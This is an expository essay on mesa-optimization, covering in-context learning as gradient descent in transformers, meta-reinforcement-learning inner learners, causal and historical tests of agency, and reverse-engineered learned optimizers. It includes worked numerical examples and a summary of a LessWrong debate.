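The learning procedure inside a network can also differ from the algorithm that trained the network. In one task, adapted from neuroscience, there are two possible first choices. Each usually leads to its own place but occasionally leads to the other, and one place gives a reward much more often. Suppose an unusual transition leads to a reward. An algorithm that only reinforces rewarded actions would repeat the first choice, while a planner would switch to the choice that usually leads to the rewarded place. Wang and colleagues trained their network with an algorithm that reinforces rewarded actions, but the network behaved like a planner. They cautioned that other strategies would produce the same pattern. For instance, a network could learn which place currently gives rewards more often and apply a fixed rule for each case, without planning.

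Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), who proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex learns in this way, measured how quickly the inner procedure responds to new rewards. In their bandit task, the payoffs alternated between stable and volatile periods. With its weights fixed, the network relied more on recent outcomes in volatile periods, as people do. Its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the outer loop's rate of 0.00005. About 37% of the units in its memory tracked how volatile the payoffs were. When the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked volatility most closely, the network learned more slowly, so those units helped set the learning rate.

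### Gradient descent inside a transformer

The networks in these experiments were recurrent, but most language models are transformers. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are vectors that represent words or other data. Its attention layers update each token using information from the others. Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The weights don't change, so the learning has to happen in the activations.

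von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how one attention layer could do this for linear regression. The context contains $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$, followed by a new input $x_q$. Suppose a linear model $y = Wx$ starts from $W = 0$ and takes one step of gradient descent on its average squared error over the examples, with step size $\eta$. Its prediction for the new input is then

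$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i^\top x_q)$$

An attention layer computes a sum of the same form. It compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each of the others, and uses the results to weight their "values". If the query is $x_q$, the keys are the $x_i$ and the values are the $y_i$, the layer's output is the prediction after one gradient step. The equivalence is exact only for linear attention, which omits the softmax. Standard transformers use the softmax to turn the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1.

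The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule $y = 2x$, so the correct answer at 3 is 6. With $\eta = 0.3$, one gradient step moves the weight from 0 to 1.5, so the model predicts 4.5 at 3. The attention layer multiplies each example's answer by its input and by 3, giving 6 and 24, then multiplies their sum by 0.15, which also gives 4.5.

The layer can subtract the updated model's prediction from each example's answer, leaving 0.5 and 1, without ever storing the number 1.5. A second layer that does the same with these remainders adds 1.125 to the prediction, making it 5.625, exactly as a second gradient step would.

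The construction proves only that such weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random regression problems. The trained weights closely matched the construction, apart from a difference in scale that does not affect the output. Averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than those used in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse together. The match between the weights is much stronger evidence than similar scores would be, because it identifies the computation the layer performs.

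The match is looser for deeper networks, which did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. Their predictions matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, which makes the steepness of the loss more even across directions. With five layers, each layer needed its own settings, and averaging the weights now increased the loss.

These networks had little choice about learning from examples, since every training problem consisted of examples and a question. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, therefore switched to predicting the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Each sequence followed its own randomly chosen rule, in which a matrix $W^*$ turned one item into the next, usually with some noise. Memorizing a single matrix would not help with the next sequence. They proposed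 that the network fits its own matrix $\Phi$ as it reads, by reducing

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{i+1} - \Phi s_i \rVert^2$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th item. They call this the mesa-objective. A trained single layer of linear attention implemented one gradient step on it almost exactly. In standard seven-layer transformers the evidence was less direct. The first layer joined each item to the one before it, which creates the pairs that a regression needs. Simple decoders could predict the next item better from later layers than from earlier ones, as they should if each layer improves the fit. The network's errors also fell along nearly the same curve as seven steps of the proposed algorithm.

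A characteristic mistake supports this account. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained transformers ordinary regression problems, written as an input, its answer, the next input, its answer and so on. A mechanism that joins every item to the previous one also treats each answer as if it led to the next, unrelated input. The transformers' predictions got worse before improving, and an ordinary least-squares program given the same wrong pairs made the same mistake.

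### Where the equivalence breaks down

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, asked when training is guaranteed to find this solution. They analyzed one layer of linear attention, trained in infinitesimally small steps from a convenient starting point, on sequences where $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$ and $W$ is diagonal with entries of magnitude 1. They proved that training converges to a model that performs one step of gradient descent on the least-squares problem if the first item in the sequence meets a symmetry condition. The condition holds, for instance, when that item's coordinates are independent draws from the same distribution with mean zero and finite moments.

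Even then, the resulting algorithm can be a poor one. After training, the layer predicts

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = W \left( \frac{c}{t-1} \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} x_i x_i^* \right) x_t$$

where $c$ is a product of learned weights and $x_i^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $x_i$. The prediction is right if the part in parentheses leaves $x_t$ unchanged. When the first item comes from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ and the training sequences are long, $c$ approaches the ratio of the fourth moment to the sixth, which is $3\sigma^4 / 15\sigma^6 = 1/(5\sigma^2)$. The average of $x_i x_i^*$ contributes a factor of $\sigma^2$, so on average the prediction is only a fifth of the true value, however long the context is. Each coordinate keeps its initial size throughout a sequence and would need its own step size, but the layer has just one. Large coordinates dominate the squared error and push that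 step size down. If the first item has a single nonzero coordinate, always of the same size, one step size is enough and the predictions become correct.

Without the symmetry condition, training generally does not lead to plain gradient descent on this problem. Zheng and colleagues proved this for sequences that always start with a vector of ones. In simulations, the trained layer instead seemed to perform a modified gradient descent in which a matrix rescales the gradient.

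These results cover small networks and artificial data, and they do not show that a full-size language model learns from its prompt by gradient descent. One other candidate is the induction head, a two-layer circuit found in transformers that finds earlier items resembling the current one and predicts whatever came after them. In the 2023 follow-up, this kind of matching became less accurate as the items gained more dimensions, while least squares was barely affected. That explains why training would favor least squares when a linear rule generates the data, but language is not generated by a linear rule. A model might well use different mechanisms for different prompts.

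### The dispute over what had emerged

In 2020, Scholl wrote about the prefrontal cortex research on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Drawing also on an interview with Matthew Botvinick, Scholl reported that a second learning algorithm had emerged without anyone designing it. This seemed to require only a system with memory, trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. Scholl took this as tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce mesa-optimizers.

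AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this was basic reinforcement-learning theory. A player who can't see which arm is better has partial information, and any good policy under partial information must depend on the history of observations, which in a bandit problem are rewards. Shah accepted calling the result a learning algorithm and agreed that the learning took place in the activations, but he objected that readers were changing their minds because of a finding they should have predicted.

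Someone in the discussion asked why the result had surprised experienced researchers if it was so obvious. The design of the 2016 experiments is part of the answer. Wang and colleagues fed the network its previous reward and action specifically so that it could learn within an episode, and they cited earlier work that had done the same for supervised learning. Duan and colleagues set out to learn a reinforcement-learning algorithm from data. Both teams designed their training to reward learning and left open only which procedure would result. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often inner learners appear when nobody is trying to create them. The next-item experiments are more relevant to that question, although their sequences also required the network to infer a new rule each time.

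Hubinger agreed with Shah that the result was no new evidence for mesa-optimization, and added that it was not evidence about the networks' internal structure either. A network that searches, one that keeps a tally and one that follows a rule of thumb can all adapt to a bandit problem. Another commenter gave an example of such a rule for a task in which the network had to learn which of two images was rewarded. The rule is to usually pick the image that has recently earned the most reward, and occasionally pick at random. This kind of rule does very well there because a single trial reveals the answer.

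One reply was that the networks use a more sophisticated method than the simple rule and track the sufficient statistics of the Bayes-optimal solution. The bandit results fit this explanation better. In games of 100 pulls with five arms, Duan and colleagues' network beat ε-greedy by 78.7 to 75.4, even though they had tuned ε-greedy for that setting. In games of ten pulls the two scored almost the same, so short games can't distinguish the explanations. Wang and colleagues' 2018 paper also gives some evidence about activity inside the network. When the two arms were linked, so that one number described both, the network's activity at the end of an episode lay along a single curve. When the arms were independent, and so needed two numbers, the pattern was more complicated.

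But a program can keep the right statistics without searching. In the two-armed game with 100 pulls, a player choosing an arm can face about 4.4 million combinations of win and loss counts for the two arms. Someone could work out the best arm for each combination in advance and store the answers in a table. A program that kept the four counts and looked up each move would play optimally without comparing any options during the game. Wang and colleagues' network had only about 10,000 weights in its recurrent layer, too few to store that table entry by entry, but it could have learned a compact formula that approximates it.

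Shah's argument works if a learning algorithm is any procedure that uses experience to improve during an episode. The lookup program and every good bandit player then qualify. Scholl's inference to mesa-optimization requires an algorithm that searches according to a criterion of its own, and neither adaptation nor well-kept statistics shows that a network contains one. The reply about Bayesian statistics requires something in between, a memory that represents what the network has learned about its task. Von Oswald and colleagues' single layer is harder to classify. Its trained weights carry out a gradient step on a known objective by multiplying past answers by similarities and adding them up, but the layer never calculates the objective's value or compares one model with another.

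## Whether an optimizer is thereby an agent

A least-squares solver can search for its answer, which von Oswald and colleagues' single attention layer does not seem to do. Given the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the solver starts with a trial slope for the line, measures the squared error, and adjusts the slope to reduce it, repeating until the slope reaches 2. This makes it an optimizer by the 2019 definition, but few people would call it an agent. If a bakery used the slope to decide how much flour to order and the orders ruined the business, the solver would still return 2 for the same points.

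A chess planner and a line-fitting solver that tries different slopes are both optimizers by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The planner scores a move by the position it would lead to. The solver scores a slope by its fit to data already collected, so nothing in its search concerns what happens after it returns an answer. Whether such a solver searches at all depends on how someone wrote it. One that uses the standard matrix formula calculates the slope directly instead of trying different ones, so it isn't an optimizer by the definition. It gives the same answer as the first solver and seems equally far from being an agent.

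### A test based on consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to affect the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit meets this criterion, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

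Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If $p$ is the chance that the mouse moves the way it chose and $q$ is the chance that the cheese is on the right, then

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

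$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.3$$

The advantage of going right is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, which is 0.4 here. If the experimenters reverse the cheese, so that $q = 0.1$, the advantage becomes −0.4 and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The same happens if they instead make the floor so slippery that $p = 0.25$. If they make both changes, the mouse should go right again.

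A system can react to a change for reasons unrelated to its goals, so the test also requires the reaction to disappear when the action no longer affects anything. If the mouse's choice had no influence on where it ended up, moving the cheese would give it no reason to choose differently. A similar check separates ends from means. When the experimenters make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned these checks into an algorithm that uses experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them. They proved the algorithm correct under several assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally.

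The mouse has to find out about each change somehow. In the version of the experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe in most detail, the mouse enters the same grid repeatedly, and the experimenters record its choice only after its learning has settled. This version therefore tests the mouse together with its learning.

### Which systems pass

If someone replaces a heater with a cooler but leaves the thermostat unchanged, the thermostat will still switch the machine on whenever the room is cold, so it is not an agent by this test. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent and the frozen policy it produces generally is not, which is the reverse of the two-level picture.

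A network trained in the mouse's place would learn to go right. With its weights frozen, it would still go right after the cheese had moved, and would get the cheese 30% of the time. Further training would teach it to go left. A network that could see the cheese would do better, since it could head for the cheese on either side without retraining. But if the floor then became so slippery that the network went the wrong way 75% of the time, it would still head towards the cheese, because with frozen weights it could not adjust to a change in what its actions do.

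Suppose a programming error makes gradient descent, running without a learner, add the gradient instead of subtracting it. On the loss $x^2/2$ with a learning rate of 0.1, a correct step multiplies $x$ by 0.9 and a faulty one multiplies it by 1.1. Nothing in the rule checks whether a step reduces the loss, so $x$ grows without limit. By contrast, if engineers reverse a game's controls while a learner is training, its experience and gradients change, and it ends up with a different policy. By this test, the base optimizer is not an agent if the term means only the update rule, but it is one if the term also includes the learner.

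Similarly, a frozen learned optimizer such as Celo2 would presumably fail the test on its own but pass it together with its learner, because the outer loop can adapt and the frozen rule cannot. In the earlier step-size example, meta-training on one-step runs settled on 0.101. If the program had added the gradient during those runs instead of subtracting it, meta-training would have settled on −0.101, which cancels the error. Meta-training could also produce a rule that passes by itself. If some of the training runs reversed the updates, a rule that receives the current loss, as VeLO does, could learn to take a trial step and change direction if the loss rose. It could then do this with its parameters frozen.

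An inner learner that plays bandits already does something similar, since it switches arms when the better arm changes between episodes. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a simple bandit algorithm, and it classifies the choice of arm as a decision and the reward as the algorithm's objective. Inner learners of this kind are therefore an important exception to their verdict on frozen policies. The exception has limits, since Wang and colleagues' networks did worse on kinds of bandit that were not in their training. It also doesn't cover every inner learner. A transformer that fits a line to the examples in its prompt adapts to those examples, but it would make the same predictions regardless of their effects.

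### What the verdict depends on

One objection is that whether a trained network counts as an agent depends on whether its training is considered part of it. Kenton and colleagues accept this. They argue that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them, so studying goal-directed behavior often requires studying that process too.

They also show that the result depends on which variables the investigator includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer either gives correct readings or doesn't. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its objective. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Without the readings, the blueprint is a decision and the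 thermometer is its objective. All three models contain some agency, but in different places. In an online reply to a reader, Kenton suggested merging variables when there are too many to test, and expected this not to affect whether investigators found any agency, but gave no results to support this.

The number of agents in a system can depend on how the system is modeled. In actor-critic training, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each will bring. The actor is trained to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic is trained to predict accurately. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds two agents here, neither of which has the reward as its objective. A model that leaves out the critic's predictions contains a single agent whose objective is the reward. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) explains that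 both descriptions are legitimate because the simpler model correctly summarizes the detailed one. The critic is relevant to the line between training process and agent because its function is to guide the actor's learning. In the detailed model, part of the training process is therefore an agent with its own objective.

Another objection is that the test is too easy to pass. The least-squares solver fails if its data count as an input, because its procedure for turning data into a slope never changes. But someone could instead treat the data as a part of the world that determines how much error each slope causes. Changing the data then changes the slope, so the solver passes, with low error as its objective. Training an image classifier would pass in the same way. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes that Kenton and colleagues' method relies on people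 to label variables by hand as ordinary variables or as mechanisms, and in this case the labels can determine whether the solver passes.

Definitions without the condition about downstream effects are even easier to satisfy. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that if a supposed agent values every outcome equally, every policy is optimal for it, so anything can count as a rational agent. Hubinger and colleagues similarly remark that the bottle cap's behavior perfectly fits the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. To exclude trivial cases, Jørgensen and colleagues require an agent's behavior to differ between at least two settings of the rest of the system. This excludes the bottle cap, but a system whose behavior changed for no purpose would still qualify, because every change is optimal for something that values all outcomes equally. Kenton and colleagues' test would exclude that system,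 since its behavior would keep changing even when the changes had no effects.

According to the essay *Feedback is central to agency*, a tree adapts to its surroundings more robustly than any machine people have built, although it runs no internal search as far as anyone knows. This is a good reason to doubt that agents need search, but it does not show that a tree passes the causal test. If growing towards the light somehow brought a tree less light, the tree would probably keep growing that way, though natural selection might favor other trees that didn't. The tree would then be like the thermostat, with natural selection in place of a designer.

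Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose a stricter standard. They require an agent's actions to stem from beliefs and desires, to make sense given its model of the world, and to have causes that an investigator can trace. The solver fails this standard however anyone labels its data, because it has no beliefs about what its answers will lead to. A small learned optimizer would probably fail too, but for a large network the answer would depend on what counts as a belief.

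MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by degree, without asking whether a system would adapt. Their score measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a goal. A mouse that can see the cheese and heads for it 80% of the time scores 0.19. Random choice scores zero, and the maximum for a choice between two options is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A frozen policy can score as highly as any other system. In Kenton and colleagues' grid, a network that always goes right gets 0.69 whether the cheese is on the right or the left, because the score gives equal credit for reliably reaching a goal and reliably avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark avoidance. Even with that correction, the score describes how well a fixed policy fits a goal and doesn't show whether the policy would follow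 the goal if it moved.

### Learning from what actions lead to

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that frozen policies can be agents because of how they came to act as they do. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a system acts when it has learned to produce an output in response to an internal state, partly because that state indicates something about its surroundings, as when a bird learns to peck at red pellets. Butlin objects that an image classifier also meets this condition, since it learns to output "panda" when its internal activity indicates a panda, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

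Butlin's proposal is that the learning must also be sensitive to instrumental value. In supervised learning, the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and the output has no effect on which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action can be worth taking because of the situation it leads to. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and adjusts it in the direction of

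$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the next situation. Suppose that opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room where one more action earns 10. All the estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update makes the full correction. On the first visit, the estimate for the action in the room rises to 10, while the estimate for opening the door stays at zero. On the second visit, the estimate for the door rises to 9. From then on, the system opens the door because of what it can do afterwards.

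Butlin counts an output as an action if it results from a process of this kind, and counts anything that performs actions as an agent. On this account, systems become agents gradually during training and remain agents after their weights are frozen. The table compares this account with the causal test. Butlin discusses the first three systems, and the answers for the others come from applying the account to new cases.

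| System on its own | Causal test | Butlin's account |
|---|---|---|
| Game-playing policy, frozen after reinforcement learning | No | Yes |
| Network trained by supervised learning to copy that policy | No | No |
| Hand-written bandit program | Yes | No |
| Frozen network that learned to play bandits by reinforcement learning | Yes | Probably |
| Adam | No | No |
| Frozen learned optimizer | Usually no | Arguably |

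Butlin excludes bandit programs on the grounds that a pull doesn't change the situation, so a program can do well without exploiting the effects of its outputs on its later inputs. That is doubtful even for simple bandits, where trying an unknown arm can be worthwhile for what it reveals. It is clearly wrong for Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed task, where the network learned to give up reward on its first pull to gain information, which looks like a very clear case of instrumental behavior. The hand-written program still fails Butlin's test, but the reason is that no learning of this kind shaped how it chooses.

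Duan and colleagues trained one network by reinforcement learning and another to imitate the Gittins strategy. Butlin's emphasis on history has the strange result that the first is an agent and the second isn't, because the second network's training only rewarded copying. Butlin accepts this sort of consequence and says that being an agent depends on a system's history as well as its current dispositions. This may not help people who want to predict what a network will do in a new situation, since the two networks could respond to the same rewards in much the same way.

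VeLO seems to meet Butlin's conditions for agency, though Butlin doesn't discuss learned optimizers. Each of its updates changes the network it is training, and so changes the next gradient it receives. It also learned to let the loss stall or rise partway through a run, apparently because this helps later. Its meta-training used only the final score of each run, without tracking which update led to which situation. This doesn't rule out agency, because Butlin counts Monte Carlo control, a method that learns from the total reward following each action, as sufficient. The same reasoning would probably apply even to a network as small as Celo2. Adam does the same job in the same program, but Butlin's account would not make it an agent, because nobody trained it. A defender could reply that the account is meant to cover only the most basic form of agency. Even so, the result undermines the earlier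 reply that an update rule cannot be an agent, however it came about.

Other writers tie agency to what a system can do. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes that process possible. On this usage, calling gradient descent a process does not rule out an agent, because every agent has a process going on inside it.

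### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Kenton and colleagues admit that their result depends on the choice of variables. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this point, arguing that whether a system is an agent can be decided only after making several choices, which together are called a reference frame. The paper starts from a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. It argues that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a prior choice. For instance, the boundary of a neural-network learner could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, unless a further principle excludes such goals.

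Adaptation is the property that matters most for inner learners. A policy that chooses different actions in different situations is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the policy itself must change, because it always responds to the same situation in the same way. An inner learner's memory makes it harder to choose between these criteria. If the input is defined as the latest reward, the network's response to the same input changes as it learns. If the input is defined as the whole history of the episode, the frozen weights implement one fixed function from histories to choices. Both descriptions are accurate, and they predict the same choices.

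Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument is philosophical, and they do not define frames mathematically or give a formal proof. They also leave open how to choose between frames, mentioning usefulness for prediction and explanation as one possible standard. That standard makes the choice less arbitrary, because the choice then depends on what one wants to predict or explain. Suppose a company has deployed a frozen policy and wants to know what will happen if the controls reverse tomorrow. It should leave the training process out, because no training will happen before then. If the company retrains the policy every night on the day's results, it should include the training process, because the policy may have adapted by the following morning.

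## Pursuing an objective and being shaped by one

Even if a learned update rule is an agent, it may not pursue the objective that shaped it. VeLO's outer loop kept the parameter changes that led to low final losses, which explains why VeLO has the parameters it has. But VeLO pursues low final loss only if, during a run, it makes each update because of how that update affects the final loss, and would make a different update if that one led to a lower final loss. The outer loop could have selected for low final loss without producing a rule that does this.

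### What selection explains

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober imagined a class in which every child reads at third-grade level. *Why you have one trait rather than another* (Helgeson, 2012) recounts the example. One explanation describes how each child learned to read. Another is that the school admitted only children who read at that level. The admission rule explains why one of the children, Sally, is in the class and some other child isn't, but it doesn't explain why Sally reads at third-grade level rather than at some other level. Sober thought that natural selection has the same limit. If selection had favored other traits, other ancestors would have survived, and this organism would never have existed to have a different trait.

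Critics reply that selection explains why a trait appeared in some past generation, and inheritance explains why a descendant has it, so selection explains the descendant's trait. Helgeson objects that explanations can't always be linked in this way. Suppose someone pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five workers to one. Pulling the lever explains why one worker died rather than five, and the death explains why there was a funeral rather than none. But pulling the lever doesn't explain why there was a funeral rather than none, since otherwise there would have been five funerals. In a later paper, *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection* (2015), Helgeson argues that neither side can win without saying what makes an organism in an alternative history the same individual. Birch disagrees in *The negative view of natural selection* (2012), arguing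 that Sober's side uses a faulty test of what is relevant to an explanation.

This puzzle mostly doesn't arise for learned update rules. Gradient-based meta-training repeatedly adjusts one set of parameters, so it is closer to teaching Sally than to admitting her, and it explains why this rule has these parameters. Researchers often add a selection step at the end, which is more like admission. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, ran meta-training from several random starting points and kept the best result.

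However, both of Sober's explanations concern how a trait came about. Excellent teaching may have brought Sally to third-grade level without giving her any interest in reading. A process can also give a thing a function without giving it a goal. Butlin follows a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, on which a feature's function is to produce whatever effect caused it to persist. The heart's function is to pump blood, which it can do well or badly, but it isn't an agent. A learned optimizer can likewise have the function of lowering its meta-loss whether or not it pursues anything.

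### How learning might supply a reason

Fred Dretske, whose conditions for action Butlin amended, tried to show how a history of learning can turn an inner state into a reason. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains the idea with a thermostat. A fall in room temperature below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the heater. The person who wired the thermostat is a different kind of cause, which Dretske calls a structuring cause, because the wiring explains why a cold room turns on the heater and not the washing machine.

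An animal can learn connections between its inner states and its movements. Dretske counts an inner state as a belief if it comes to cause a movement because it indicates something about the world. The animal's basic desire for some result is its tendency to form such connections when a movement brings that result about.

This account places the belief in the learned optimizer and the desire in the outer loop that trains it. Suppose meta-training has connected a memory state that indicates large recent gradients to smaller steps, because smaller steps worked better when gradients were large. That state would be a very simple belief. But the tendency to form connections that lower the meta-loss belongs to the outer loop and stops when engineers freeze the rule, so the frozen rule would have beliefs about gradients but no desire for a low meta-loss.

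Ludwig rejects Dretske's account, partly because people can explain an action by its reasons without knowing anything about the distant past. Someone who came into existence five minutes ago could still open a window to get fresh air. Ludwig also argues that, on this account, a state becomes a belief only once learning has connected it to a movement, so its being a belief can't explain the connection. The objection that matters most for update rules is that a state that learning has tied to one response explains only that response. The belief that someone has insulted me, by contrast, might lead to a retort, an elaborate revenge or nothing at all, depending on what else I believe and want.

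The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) made a related point about whole organisms in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. They wrote that organisms are best thought of as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness, because natural selection cannot fit behavior to an individual's situation. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates this with taste. If taste buds maximized fitness, lettuce might start to taste delicious to people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients. A frozen update rule is similar because the outer loop no longer corrects it when a run goes badly.

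### Three tests

These ideas suggest three questions to ask about a rule that supposedly pursues its meta-objective:

1. Does the rule have access to the meta-objective, either as an input or as an estimate that it computes?
2. If the meta-objective changes but the rule's inputs do not, does the rule change course?
3. If its usual means stop working, does it compensate by doing something else?

The second test seems unfair, because no system can respond to a change it can't detect. If a company secretly changes its bonus scheme, its salespeople will carry on as before, even though they still want the bonus. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that a system pursues nothing, but it does narrow down what the system might be pursuing. The salespeople want the bonus, however it is earned, and would change their methods if they learned of the new scheme, whereas a frozen rule may have no input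 for that information.

A system that pursues an objective can still fail the third test through incompetence, just as someone who wants to get home may not know what to do when the trains stop. Passing isn't conclusive either, because an engineer can fit a heating system with a backup that switches on when the main boiler fails. The test provides stronger evidence when the breakdowns are less like anything the rule encountered in training. It resembles the causal test of agency but concerns one particular objective.

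A learned step size fails all three. It is a single number, which holds no information about how the run will end. In the earlier example, the best step size was 0.101 for a one-step run and 0.173 for a 20-step run, but a frozen 0.101 stays at 0.101 when the designer starts caring about the longer run. Now make the loss three times as steep in the $x$ direction. Each step multiplies $x$ by

$$1 - 30 \times 0.101 = -2.03$$

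so the error changes sign and more than doubles every time. After ten steps it is about 1,200 times as large as at the start. The gradients grow at the same rate, so evidence of the failure is arriving at every step, but the rule has no way of using it. It keeps stepping towards the minimum and overshooting by more each time.

### Inside neural update rules

Neural update rules have more room for an estimate of the meta-objective, and they would need one to pursue it. In the general form that Lifshitz and colleagues give, the rule can use the current gradient and parameters, while the meta-loss adds up the losses at all $K$ steps. After five steps of a 20-step run, fifteen of those losses don't exist yet. A rule therefore can't receive its meta-objective as an input and would have to predict it, as a chess player has to predict the result of a game in progress. The question is whether meta-training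 has produced anything that makes such a prediction.

The most detailed search for the mechanisms inside such rules is by Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*. They meta-trained recurrent networks to minimize the average training loss on four tasks:

- random linear regression problems;
- the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley with two parameters, from many starting points;
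- a small network that separates two crescent-shaped clusters of points;
- a convolutional network that recognizes handwritten digits.

The learned rule's only input was the gradient, and a separate copy updated each parameter. On every task, the rule had a lower average loss than Adam and two other standard optimizers, which the researchers had tuned by trying 2,500 settings.

They treated each rule as a system with a memory $h$ that changes with the gradient $g$ and determines the change to the parameter $x$:

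$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, g_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + w^\top h_{k+1}$$

At any given memory state, the rule is just a curve that turns a gradient into a parameter change, and the slope of the curve is the effective learning rate. To see how the memory moves, they looked for fixed points, which are states where it would stay put if the gradient stayed constant. Close to a fixed point, simple linear equations describe the network well, and its memory splits into components that each follow

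$$v_{k+1} = \beta v_k + \alpha g_k + \text{constant}$$

This is the formula for momentum, where $\beta$ is the share of the previous value that carries over. Some of the networks had learned the same $\beta$ as the best hand-tuned momentum optimizer and performed just as well.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found other familiar techniques too. The curve flattens out for large gradients, which stops a single large gradient from causing a huge step. This flattening took effect quite often on the Rosenbrock function but rarely mattered on linear regression, where few gradients were large enough. When large gradients persist, they also push the memory into a region where the whole curve is shallower, so the learning rate falls. Adam achieves something similar by a different mechanism, dividing by the size of recent gradients. The rule for digit recognition also used lower learning rates for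 some types of parameter than for others, although the researchers stress that this finding is only a correlation.

The learning-rate schedule may be the most revealing discovery. On linear regression and digit recognition, the memory drifts along a set path even when the gradient is zero, and the learning rate changes as it drifts. This part of the rule works like a timer that suits the runs on which the outer loop trained it and continues the same way regardless of how the current run is going.

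None of these mechanisms predicts the later losses. Maheswaranathan and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand how the parts fit together, so their analysis could have missed something. Still, each copy of the rule receives only the gradient of one parameter, which is very little to base a forecast on. *Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022) describes a method that trains a neural update rule and then searches for a simpler formula that gives roughly the same outputs from the same inputs. To the extent that the formula works as well as the network, the network's success didn't depend on anything more elaborate than the formula.

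### A move that might look ahead

In *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023) compared learned updates with gradients and found a hint of something closer to foresight. Many networks have directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the output, for instance by doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it. The gradient never points along such a direction, because moving that way doesn't change the loss. The learned rules' updates did, mainly at the start of a run, when the loss was falling fastest. When the researchers penalized this during meta-training, the resulting rules were much slower.

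A tiny network shows why such a move could help. Suppose its output is $ab$, the target is 1, and the loss is $(ab-1)^2/2$. The output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.125 both at $a = b = 0.707$ and at $a = 2$, $b = 0.25$, but the slope is about 0.5 at the first point and about 1.0 at the second. A rule that moved from the first point to the second would not reduce the loss immediately, but it could then descend about twice as fast. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that learned rules may search for better starting points in this way, and leave the connection for future work.

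If they are right, the rules do sometimes give up immediate progress for later progress. But Lion, a simple optimizer found by an automated search over programs, also moves along these directions, because it changes every parameter by the same amount. When Sobotka and colleagues blended Lion's updates with those of ordinary gradient descent, a larger share of Lion increased this movement and improved performance. The movement can therefore be useful even in a rule that, like Lion, doesn't look ahead.

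### When the objective or the means change

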